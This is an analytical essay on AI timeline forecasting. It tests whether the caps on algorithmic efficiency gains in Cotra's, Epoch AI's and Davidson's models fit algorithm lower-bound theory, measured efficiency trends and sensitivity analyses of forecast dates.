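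The individual items show why the conversion fails. Better coordination makes a large team of AI systems more capable, but it does little to reduce the computation needed to train one of them to human level. The figure for human differences equates 100 IQ points with ten times the computation. Converting that into a reduction in computation assumes that a learner with the better design could reach the original level with a tenth as much. That may be reasonable for one factor of ten, but applying it sixteen times implies that a learner could reach the original level in less time than it takes to read a page.

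One part of the estimate, the 2 to 6 OOM step from the automated researcher to human learning, can go into a model like Cotra's because it already measures downward improvement, the reduction in compute needed for a fixed ability. The step starts from the date of full automation, so a forecaster whose compute requirement assumes 2020 algorithms has to add the algorithmic gains between 2020 and that date. Some of the gains from better data would also be downward, but Forethought doesn't estimate how much, and thinks the downward limit could be much smaller than the upward one.

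### Problems with a known limit

Computer scientists can sometimes prove how far an algorithm could improve. A simple case is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive entries with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces its history. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years he had reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos had reduced it to n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. No method can take fewer than about n steps, because it has to look at every number at least once.

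For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n makes the calculation a trillion times faster, a gain of 12 OOM. This gain took five years and far exceeds any of Cotra's caps, but algorithms for this problem then permanently stopped improving. By comparison, hardware became about 30,000 times faster over 30 years, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

The limit is exact, but it grows with the length of the list, from 6 OOM for 1,000 numbers to 18 OOM for a billion. Sherry and Thompson show the same effect in algorithms that search a data set for the entry most similar to a given one, where the improvement is 15-fold for 100 entries and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. If learning algorithms behaved at all like this, no single cap would suit both today's models and one that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train.

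Sherry and Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms, each covering one problem, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They counted an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case number of steps by more than a constant factor. The average family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size 1,000, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

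Improvements have become rarer since the 1970s, which could mean that researchers have run out of easy ideas or that they have reached the limits. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, tried to settle this by collecting the proven lower bounds for the same families. Over three-quarters of the problems already had algorithms very close to optimal, so Liu suggests that the slowdown may largely be a sign of success.

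This record supports the general idea of a cap, since progress on most of these problems has nearly reached its limit, but it gives little support to caps of 2 to 5 OOM in particular. Most of the families showed either almost no improvement or enormous improvement. Someone who knew only this history would expect a cap to be either very small or very large, whereas Epoch AI's distribution has a single peak in the middle.

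Many limits on algorithms depend on unproven assumptions. The standard method for counting the edits needed to turn one string of length n into another takes about n² steps, and decades of attempts haven't lowered the exponent. In *Tight(er) Bounds for Similarity Measures, Smoothed Approximation and Broadcasting*, Künnemann proves that a substantially faster method would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds roughly that for a basic problem in logic, no method is much better than trying every possibility. Most experts may believe this hypothesis, but nobody has proved it. It is notoriously hard to prove that solving a problem must take much longer than reading the input, even when the problem can be stated in one line.

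### Fields without a known limit

Sherry and Thompson required algorithms to guarantee the exact answer, so they left out problems that people solve by approximation and rules of thumb. Learning has more in common with those problems. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at problems of this kind in Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimisation, and machine learning. Across many of the tasks, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

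Sherry and Thompson found that progress came in rare, large jumps, while Grace found mostly small steps that add up to a fairly smooth curve. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, with roughly half of the gain coming from hardware. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Solvers in the satisfiability competitions became only 5% to 15% faster each year, though progress on individual problems varied widely.

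The total gain in such fields can exceed Cotra's largest cap. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that the time to solve mixed integer programs on fixed hardware halved about 19 times from 1996 to 2017, a gain of 5.8 OOM in 21 years. Cotra knew of this trend and capped improvement in AI algorithms at 2 to 5 OOM over 80 years. The example isn't typical, however. Grace warns that mixed integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much, and that problems chosen in advance, as in competitions, give a fairer picture. She also thinks that easily measured abilities tend to improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about.

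A slowdown in these fields isn't good evidence of a ceiling either, because the slowdown depends on the unit used to measure progress. Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy for several machine learning tasks. But a one-point gain halves the errors when accuracy is 98% and removes only 2% of them when it is 50%. Progress that looks slow in percentage points may be steady when measured by the compute needed to reach a given score. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, points out that Grace's findings also stop in 2013, shortly before machine learning sped up.

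### What a proof about learning would need

Proving a lower bound requires a precise statement of the problem, and nobody has yet defined transformative AI mathematically. The surveys also deal mostly with the worst case, an input that an adversary picks to make the algorithm slow. A learner only has to cope with the actual world, whose regularities may make learning far easier than the worst case.

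Limits on individual parts of a training run don't establish a cap on total algorithmic improvement. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two matrices with N rows and N columns takes about N³ steps with the school method, and every method needs at least about N² because it has to read all the entries. With N at 10,000, better multiplication could save at most 4 OOM. In practice it would save much less, since the methods with the best theoretical scaling have too much fixed overhead, and Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of them. But researchers can also change which multiplications a training run performs and how many, and the N² minimum doesn't limit those savings.

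A bound on learning would also have to specify how much knowledge can be built into the algorithm beforehand, because the minimum training compute depends on it. A program that already contains the finished network needs no training compute, but it would not count as a better learning algorithm. Many cases fall between a blank network and a finished one, including what a newborn inherits from evolution and the hand-written knowledge on Forethought's list.

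An algorithm that starts with little built-in knowledge must at least read its training data. If a transformative system needs as much experience as a person, a billion seconds, reading it takes at least 10⁹ operations at one number per second, or 10¹⁵ at a million numbers per second. The brain performs about 10²⁴ operations during a human upbringing, which is 9 to 15 OOM more. The lowest possible training requirement could be anywhere in that gap, or above it if researchers never find a method as good as the brain's. The short-horizon anchor starts near 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the cap on improvement is 7.5 OOM if the minimum is what the brain uses, and 16.5 to 22.5 OOM if it is only the compute needed to read the data.

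## What measured efficiency gains say about the caps

Arguments from the brain and from lower bounds leave the smallest possible training requirement uncertain by many OOM. Measurements of past progress can also test a cap, which is too low if algorithms have already improved by more than it allows. Cotra's caps, of 2 to 5 OOM between 2020 and 2100, are small enough to test against the first six years of progress.

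### The record up to 2023

The best-known early measurement comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular models and looked for the training run at each date that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, with the least compute. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than the original training run, a gain of 1.6 OOM in seven years. Cotra knew of this result when she allowed 2 OOM for the next 80 years under her lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

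The measured gain depends on the starting point. Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images. The gain also depends on the performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out. Better algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with a little more compute, but all-important when the target is hard, because an old design might need an arbitrarily large training run.

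*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time, which is also for image classifiers. The upper end is close to the two-year halving time that Cotra assumed for three of her anchors.

The usual figure for language models is a threefold efficiency gain a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed models released between 2012 and 2023. The paper represents better algorithms with a scaling law in which a model's parameters and training text count for more each year, at a constant exponential rate. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

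This method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any one year. Epoch AI acknowledges in its 2026 review of the evidence that this is false, and reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the estimate. At that rate, algorithms would gain about 0.05 OOM a year and would not reach even a 2 OOM cap until the late 2050s.

### Estimates from newer models

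Most tests of language models stop being useful within a year or two because the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability and each test a difficulty, and the values are those that best reproduce 1,324 scores in a statistical model.

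To separate algorithms from compute, they needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the training recipe stays the same. Only three model families gave them enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. They write

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the slope within a family and b is the quality of the algorithms. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k averaging 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

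Twelve models are a small sample for estimating k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Allowing for statistical error, the yearly gain ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Scher, set a series of target scores on an index of ten tests. For each target, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some pass through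 only two models. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

GPT-4, from March 2023, is the earliest model in this data, so the line for a target just below GPT-4's score is probably the most useful. It includes eight record-setting models over 28 months and falls 8.6-fold a year, or just over two orders of magnitude in total.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimated much slower progress from a controlled experiment. They trained small models from scratch with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han expected a low figure because they tested only small models and published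 methods, and left out synthetic data.

In a review that predates that experiment, Epoch AI guesses that progress is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60.

### The 2020 caps at these rates

The table shows when algorithms would reach each of Cotra's caps if they improved at a constant rate from the start of 2020.

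| Measurement | Gain per year | 2 OOM | 3 OOM | 4 OOM | 5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controlled runs (Patel and Han) | 1.57-fold | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
| Image classifiers (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7-fold | 2028 | 2033 | 2037 | 2042 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Combined tests (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Epoch AI's guess for current progress | 10-fold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |

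If algorithms have improved threefold a year, they have already passed four of the six anchors' caps, two of which are 2 OOM and two 3 OOM. At sixfold a year, they have passed all six. The bottom row probably overstates the gains, because Epoch AI's guess is about recent progress and nobody has shown that algorithms improved that quickly in 2020.

Cotra would not have accepted this calculation as it stands, because she lengthened the measured halving time by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, depending on the anchor. If a forecaster applies the same multipliers to the newer rates, algorithmic progress at threefold a year reaches its cap in 2029 for the short- and medium-horizon anchors, in 2035 for the evolution anchor, and between those years for the other three. At sixfold a year, it would have reached the short- and medium-horizon caps in 2025 and would reach the last cap in 2029.

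With her discount and the threefold rate, progress has not yet exceeded any cap. But under these assumptions the caps leave room for 9 to 16 years of progress, compared with 20 to 33 years under the 2020 halving times. Nothing about the newer measurements explains why progress should end that much sooner.

### Which gains count against a cap

The caps apply to the compute needed for the first transformative system, which nobody has measured. The closest quantity is the compute that 2020 methods would have needed to match today's best models, but nobody ran those methods at the enormous scale required to find it. Scher's lines measure catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already demonstrated.

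Developers who are catching up have advantages that the first developer lacks. One is distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of 1.5 OOM if the teacher's own training compute is excluded, as it usually is in such estimates. The first transformative system will have no transformative teacher, so this kind of saving can't reduce the compute it needs.

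Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason and still get a sixfold gain. But outsiders often can't tell which models were distilled, so some probably remain in the data. Scher notes that their results change little when they include the known distilled models, which suggests either that distillation matters less than expected or that the exclusion missed most of it.

Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their scores for a given training run but takes more compute per answer. Scher uses their scores at the highest reasoning effort and counts only training compute. Cotra's neural network anchors fix how much compute the system uses while running. A reduction in training compute that depends on longer reasoning therefore doesn't fit her equation unless running compute goes up too.

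Developers also train their models with the tests in mind. Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Epoch AI finds this plausible partly because a tenfold yearly gain is otherwise hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

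In Patel and Han's experiment, better text improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. These gains overlap, since multiplying them would give 44 and the combined gain was 15. Whether a saving comes from data or code makes no difference in a timeline model, provided that it carries over to the transformative task. Savings from text that developers have filtered to improve multiple-choice scores may not carry over very well. But Cotra already lengthened her halving times to allow for poor transfer, so using the same objection to defend her caps counts it twice.

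Gains on different targets can't be added into one total either. Suppose algorithms gained 1.6 OOM on image recognition, then 2 OOM on matching GPT-4. We can't tell from either figure how much less compute either task would take with the other period's improvements, so the sum of 3.6 OOM doesn't measure the total gain on either task. The rows of the table above assume a single target throughout.

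### Gains that grow with the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the efficiency gains in language models to individual inventions. They put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, or 4.3 OOM, following the 2024 study. They then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

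No single replacement doubled the compute the network needed. An older way of keeping signals in the network at a stable size raised it 1.87-fold, an older rule for adjusting the parameters 1.67-fold, and an older way of representing word order 1.44-fold. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made almost no difference. The effects also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the product of the separate effects was 3.55.

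They also made a larger change, replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, a leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. Three improvements were hard to test directly: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for these three, the total gain was about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

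Their proposed explanation is that some gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer improved faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla study's rebalancing of model size and training data gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, which still leaves a 6.5-fold gap. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

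This reconstruction is fragile. Epoch AI objects that it extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The direction of the result is more certain than its size because the Transformer's advantage was already growing within the range they tested.

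Their fitted curves also make it clear why one capped multiplier can't describe a gain of this kind. The part of the error that further training can remove falls with compute, C, as follows:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two equal shows that a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with C FLOP while using less compute by a factor of about C^0.28 / 4,200. This factor is 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and nearly 60,000 at 10³⁰. If someone compared the two designs at 10¹⁶ FLOP and set a generous cap of 100-fold, the cap would be too low for every run above about 10²⁰ FLOP, even if no one invented anything new.

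A cap on algorithmic progress therefore has to specify a compute scale. For Cotra's equation, that scale is at least 10²⁸ FLOP, the requirement under her lowest anchor. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs were roughly 11 orders of magnitude smaller than that.

### Counting from 2020 instead of 2012

Measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline as much as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

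Cotra counts algorithmic progress from 2020, three years after the Transformer appeared, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM belongs in her starting requirement rather than in later progress. If the reconstruction is roughly right, most of the threefold yearly gain is not evidence against her caps.

Without the 352-fold gain from early Transformers, the reconstruction leaves a 9.6-fold gain by 2023. If the unexplained 6.5-fold gain also came entirely from newer ideas, the total is about 63-fold, or 1.8 OOM, just below her smallest cap. Some of these improvements probably came before 2020, which would lower the total further.

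But the estimate covers only the main training run and stops in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason gave another tenfold gain. Including it brings the total to about 2.8 OOM, which is above the 2 OOM caps and close to the 3 OOM ones. The lowest caps therefore look too small even on an accounting that excludes most of the recorded gains, unless one rejects the reasoning gain because each answer takes extra compute.

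Scale dependence can also make a low cap look worse. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text, and the Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets, and for very large runs the saving grows roughly with the square root of compute. At 10³¹ FLOP, the median short-horizon requirement, the saving would be about 35,000-fold, or 4.5 OOM, compared with the 2 OOM Cotra allowed for all algorithmic improvement.

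That figure comes from taking "the algorithms of 2020" literally. It is not a realistic measure of progress, because no developer would have scaled up a bad recipe that far without noticing. How much compute those algorithms would have needed at 10³¹ FLOP depends on whether we let their users fix obvious mistakes along the way, and timeline models don't specify this.

Later evidence suggests that other gains depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. The gain from filtering training data may instead shrink with scale. Filtering helps small models, which have little capacity to spare, but Forethought cites a paper claiming that with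 enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from better text could therefore be smaller in larger runs.

Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought also calculates how much of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was available without increasing training compute. The gain was 21,400-fold for training runs that grew over the period and 155-fold for a run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with nearly all of the smaller gain coming from the original switch to Transformers. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second.

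### Whether a ceiling would show in advance

No series in machine learning shows a clear slowdown. Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains in image recognition surprisingly regular, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a steady exponential improvement over the last decade. Ho and colleagues find a possible acceleration, with the capability of the best models in their data rising by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But these rates include the effect of more compute, and their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none. When a reader asked Scher whether developers might be running out of ideas, he replied that the rapid progress in his data suggested the opposite, if anything.

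These studies would have had trouble detecting a slowdown. The 2024 language-model study uses equations with a constant exponential rate, and Scher fits straight lines. The estimates are also so imprecise that if the halving time had doubled from 7 months to 14 partway through the record, both values would still fall inside the 95% interval for language models.

Growing inputs can also hide a slowdown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of about 140% a year since the release of ChatGPT, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. With inputs growing this fast, progress could stay steady even as each researcher achieved less and less. One would expect that decline from either ordinary diminishing returns or a ceiling that starts to slow progress early.

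What we can learn about a cap from measured efficiency gains depends on how the model slows progress near the cap. In Cotra's model, and very nearly in Epoch AI's, algorithms improve at full speed until they reach the cap, so the measurements can rule out only caps that algorithms have already passed. After 3 OOM of progress, the record would be the same under a cap of 5 OOM as under a cap of 12, and more precise measurements would not help tell them apart.

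Measured efficiency gains do little to constrain Epoch AI's distribution for the cap, which has a median of 5.2 OOM. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2022, the starting point in Epoch's equation, they would have gained 2.3 OOM by October 2026. That would rule out the lowest tenth of the distribution and raise the median of the rest to 5.7 OOM. At sixfold a year, the gain would be 3.7 OOM and the median would rise to 6.7 OOM. At tenfold, the median would rise to 7.7 OOM. Even taken at face value, the tenfold rate raises the median by only 2.5 OOM and leaves the upper tail a matter of opinion.

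A gradual ceiling would be easier to detect. If the speed of progress were proportional to the distance remaining, then after 3 OOM it would be 40% of its original value under a 5 OOM ceiling and 75% under a 12 OOM ceiling. Measurements would have to improve a good deal to distinguish the two. Newer estimates tend to be higher than older ones, which is mild evidence against a nearby ceiling of this kind, but the older and newer estimates use different methods and count different gains.

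If progress flattened, that would not prove there is a ceiling either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them. Measured progress would then stall whenever training runs stopped growing, and resume when they grew again. Sherry and Thompson found a slowdown in older fields, after a decade in which researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families. That slowdown was just as ambiguous until Liu compared it with proven lower bounds, and there are no such bounds for learning.

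A forecaster may learn more about a cap by looking at where the gains came from than by extending the trend. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and they point out that selecting from a fixed stock of text can improve it only so far. If most of the progress has come from better text, that part has its own limit. Developers might get past that limit with synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test.

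## How much the forecast date depends on the cap

Measurements of past progress are consistent with caps from a few orders of magnitude (OOM) to a dozen or more. The crossing condition determines how many years the forecast date moves for each OOM change in the cap, and therefore how much this uncertainty matters to a forecaster.

### What one OOM of cap is worth

Let G be the gap, in OOM, between the largest training run of the base year and the compute requirement. Algorithms gain a OOM a year and physical compute grows by c OOM a year. Without a cap, the two together close the gap after

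T = G / (a + c) years

By then algorithms have contributed a × T. A cap K at least that large has no effect on the date. Under a smaller cap, algorithms fall short by a × T − K, and physical compute has to make up the shortfall alone:

delay = (a × T − K) / c

While the cap binds, the forecast date simplifies to (G − K) / c, which doesn't depend on a. Each OOM added to the cap therefore makes the date 1/c years earlier.

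The cap binds if it covers less than a / (a + c) of the gap, because that is the fraction of total growth that algorithms supply.

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, for example, has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 3 × 10²³, so G is 11. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's data, gives annual growth of 3.6-fold (0.56 OOM) for physical compute and threefold (0.48 OOM) for algorithms. Without a cap, the gap closes at these rates in 10.6 years, or about 2031, with algorithms supplying 5.1 OOM. Cotra caps algorithmic improvement for this anchor at 3 OOM. Physical compute needs another 3.7 years to supply the missing 2.1 OOM, so the capped date is about 2034.

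Now suppose that physical growth falls to 0.2 OOM a year after 2030 because developers can't keep raising their budgets so fast. With the cap, the two sources have closed 8.6 OOM of the gap by 2030, and the remaining 2.4 OOM take twelve more years, which moves the date to 2042. Without the cap, only 0.6 OOM remain in 2030, algorithms keep improving, and the date is still about 2031. The cap now delays the forecast date by eleven years, instead of less than four.

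These dates are only illustrative, because they use the median of a single anchor and assume that the threefold gain carries over fully to transformative AI, which Cotra doubted. The example shows why the cap matters most when compute grows slowly. Algorithms then have to close a larger share of the gap, so the cap is more likely to bind, and compute takes longer to make up each order of magnitude of progress that the cap rules out.

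| Growth in physical compute | OOM a year | Years per OOM of cap |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend, 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Cotra's inputs, 2025 to the early 2040s | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Flat funding, with chips improving 1.4-fold a year | 0.15 | 7 |
| Cotra's inputs after spending reaches 1% of GDP | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| Superforecasters' inputs from the 2022 tournament | 0.11 | 9 |

A forecast that puts transformative AI within the current boom in spending is fairly robust to mistakes about the cap. If the cap is two orders of magnitude too low, the forecast date is at most about four years too late. In a forecast for the second half of the century, the same mistake can make the date fifteen or more years too late.

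### Why the rate and the cap have to change together

The next table repeats the example with four rates of algorithmic progress and several caps. Physical growth again slows to 0.2 OOM per year after 2030.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Cap of 3 OOM | Cap of 5 OOM | Cap of 8 OOM | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra's rate) | 2042 | 2041 | 2041 | 2041 |
| 3-fold | 2042 | 2032 | 2031 | 2031 |
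| 6-fold | 2042 | 2032 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10-fold | 2042 | 2032 | 2027 | 2027 |

With a cap of 3 orders of magnitude, raising the rate of algorithmic improvement from 1.4-fold to tenfold a year doesn't change the forecast date. Algorithms reach the cap sooner, but the date still depends on when enough physical compute is available. At Cotra's rate, removing the cap brings the date forward by only a year, because there is little time for algorithms to improve beyond the cap before then.

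In a model with a hard stop and fixed inputs, the date responds to either the rate or the cap, never to both at once. Someone who tests the two inputs one at a time can conclude that neither matters, even though changing both together moves the date by up to fifteen years. (In Epoch AI's model, which samples its inputs, some draws are sensitive to the rate and others to the cap, so both affect the overall result.)

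This is a practical problem because a modeller updating an old forecast will tend to replace the rate and keep the cap. New measurements of the rate appear every year, but nobody has measured the cap.

### Reruns with other people's inputs

Several people have rerun these models with new inputs, but none of the reruns described here isolates the effect of the cap, and no published study appears to have done so.

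Hadshar reran Cotra's model with the tournament superforecasters' inputs but left the caps unchanged. This gave the 2090 median and lowered the chance that enough compute would be available by 2050 from 46% to 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to 60%. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to the price of compute and spending on the largest training run. The superforecasters' predictions implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 in Cotra's model, and that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

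With those inputs, the caps matter more than in any other published version of the model. Physical compute grows by only 0.11 OOM a year, so raising the caps by one OOM moves the forecast about nine years earlier. At the superforecasters' rate, algorithmic progress reaches even Cotra's largest cap by the early 2050s, nearly four decades before the median forecast date. The tournament didn't ask about the caps, but adding 2 OOM to each would bring the median forward by about 18 years, to the early 2070s.

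The 2090 date also differs from the superforecasters' own view. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. They evidently disagreed with parts of the model other than the three inputs they forecast.

Hadshar did the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, changing the rate of algorithmic progress, current spending and the growth of spending. The median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the tournament experts' inputs. Hadshar again left the cap at its default distribution.

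In this model, the rate of algorithmic progress was the second-largest cause of the change, close behind spending growth, whereas Cotra's caps had made it almost irrelevant to her model's 2090 date. The midpoint of the superforecasters' range is roughly 0.1 OOM a year after Epoch AI's adjustment for transfer between domains, or about 4 OOM by 2065. Just over a third of the sampled caps are lower than that. In the other simulations, algorithms are still improving in 2065, so a faster rate would bring the date forward.

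Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, adjusted Cotra's model in the opposite direction and got a median of about 2036 instead of 2052. He shortened the halving time of algorithmic progress from 2–3.5 years to 1.3–1.6 years. He also assumed that a transformative model would run at about a third of the brain's processing rate, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's rate, and he moved weight away from the evolution and genome anchors. His table of changes doesn't include the caps, though he mentions some smaller changes as well.

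If he kept Cotra's caps, faster algorithmic progress can explain only part of the shift. At his halving times, algorithms reach the 2 OOM caps of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors around 2030 and the medium-horizon cap around 2034. These three anchors have 69% of his weight, and all three reach their caps before his median date. The caps don't limit the effect of the lower processing rate, which cuts the compute requirement of each neural network anchor by 1.5 OOM directly, and by more because a smaller network needs less training data.

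### Crox's update of the Full Takeoff Model

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. With its original default inputs, the model had predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy by about 2040. The average across Crox's scenarios was 2030, and people now often cite that date as the result of correcting the growth rates.

Crox replaced Davidson's growth in effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with about 12-fold, using Epoch AI's trends. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², counted with 2022 algorithms. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate roughly 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP and 2.5% leaves a little over 5 to go, which gives the new requirement.

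The faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. The lower requirement therefore affected the date at least as much as the faster growth, and it is more debatable. Crox calls the 2.5% hard to ground empirically, and his scenarios vary it from 1% to 10%.

Crox changed the speed of algorithmic progress but reports no change to any ceiling on it. He kept Davidson's returns to software research at 1.25 and raised the growth of research input to 2.4-fold a year to match the 3-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI had measured (2.4^1.25 is about 3). In his conservative scenario, he lowered the gain to 1.5-fold a year.

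A cap would probably have made little difference to his date. GPT-4, trained in 2022, used roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gap to his requirement is 6.8 OOM. At the growth rates of the worked example, algorithms supply 46% of that, or 3.1 OOM. Only a cap below 3.1 OOM, counted from 2022, would bind, and each missing OOM would cost less than two years while the boom in compute lasted. Under the original requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, algorithms would have had to supply 4.8 OOM. By lowering the requirement, Crox also made the forecast much less dependent on how far algorithms can improve. (The explosive phase is another matter. His simulated algorithms improve by 6 to 7 OOM in the two years around full automation, and a low cap would prevent most of that.)

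Astral Codex Ten reports different growth rates from those in this comparison. It says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. The higher rates nearly agree, since 10.7 combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a threefold gain from algorithms, and Crox's 12 assumes fourfold growth in physical compute. The difference between the lower rates, 2.5 and 3.6, matters more, because closing a gap of 11 OOM takes 28 years at 2.5-fold a year and 20 years at 3.6-fold.

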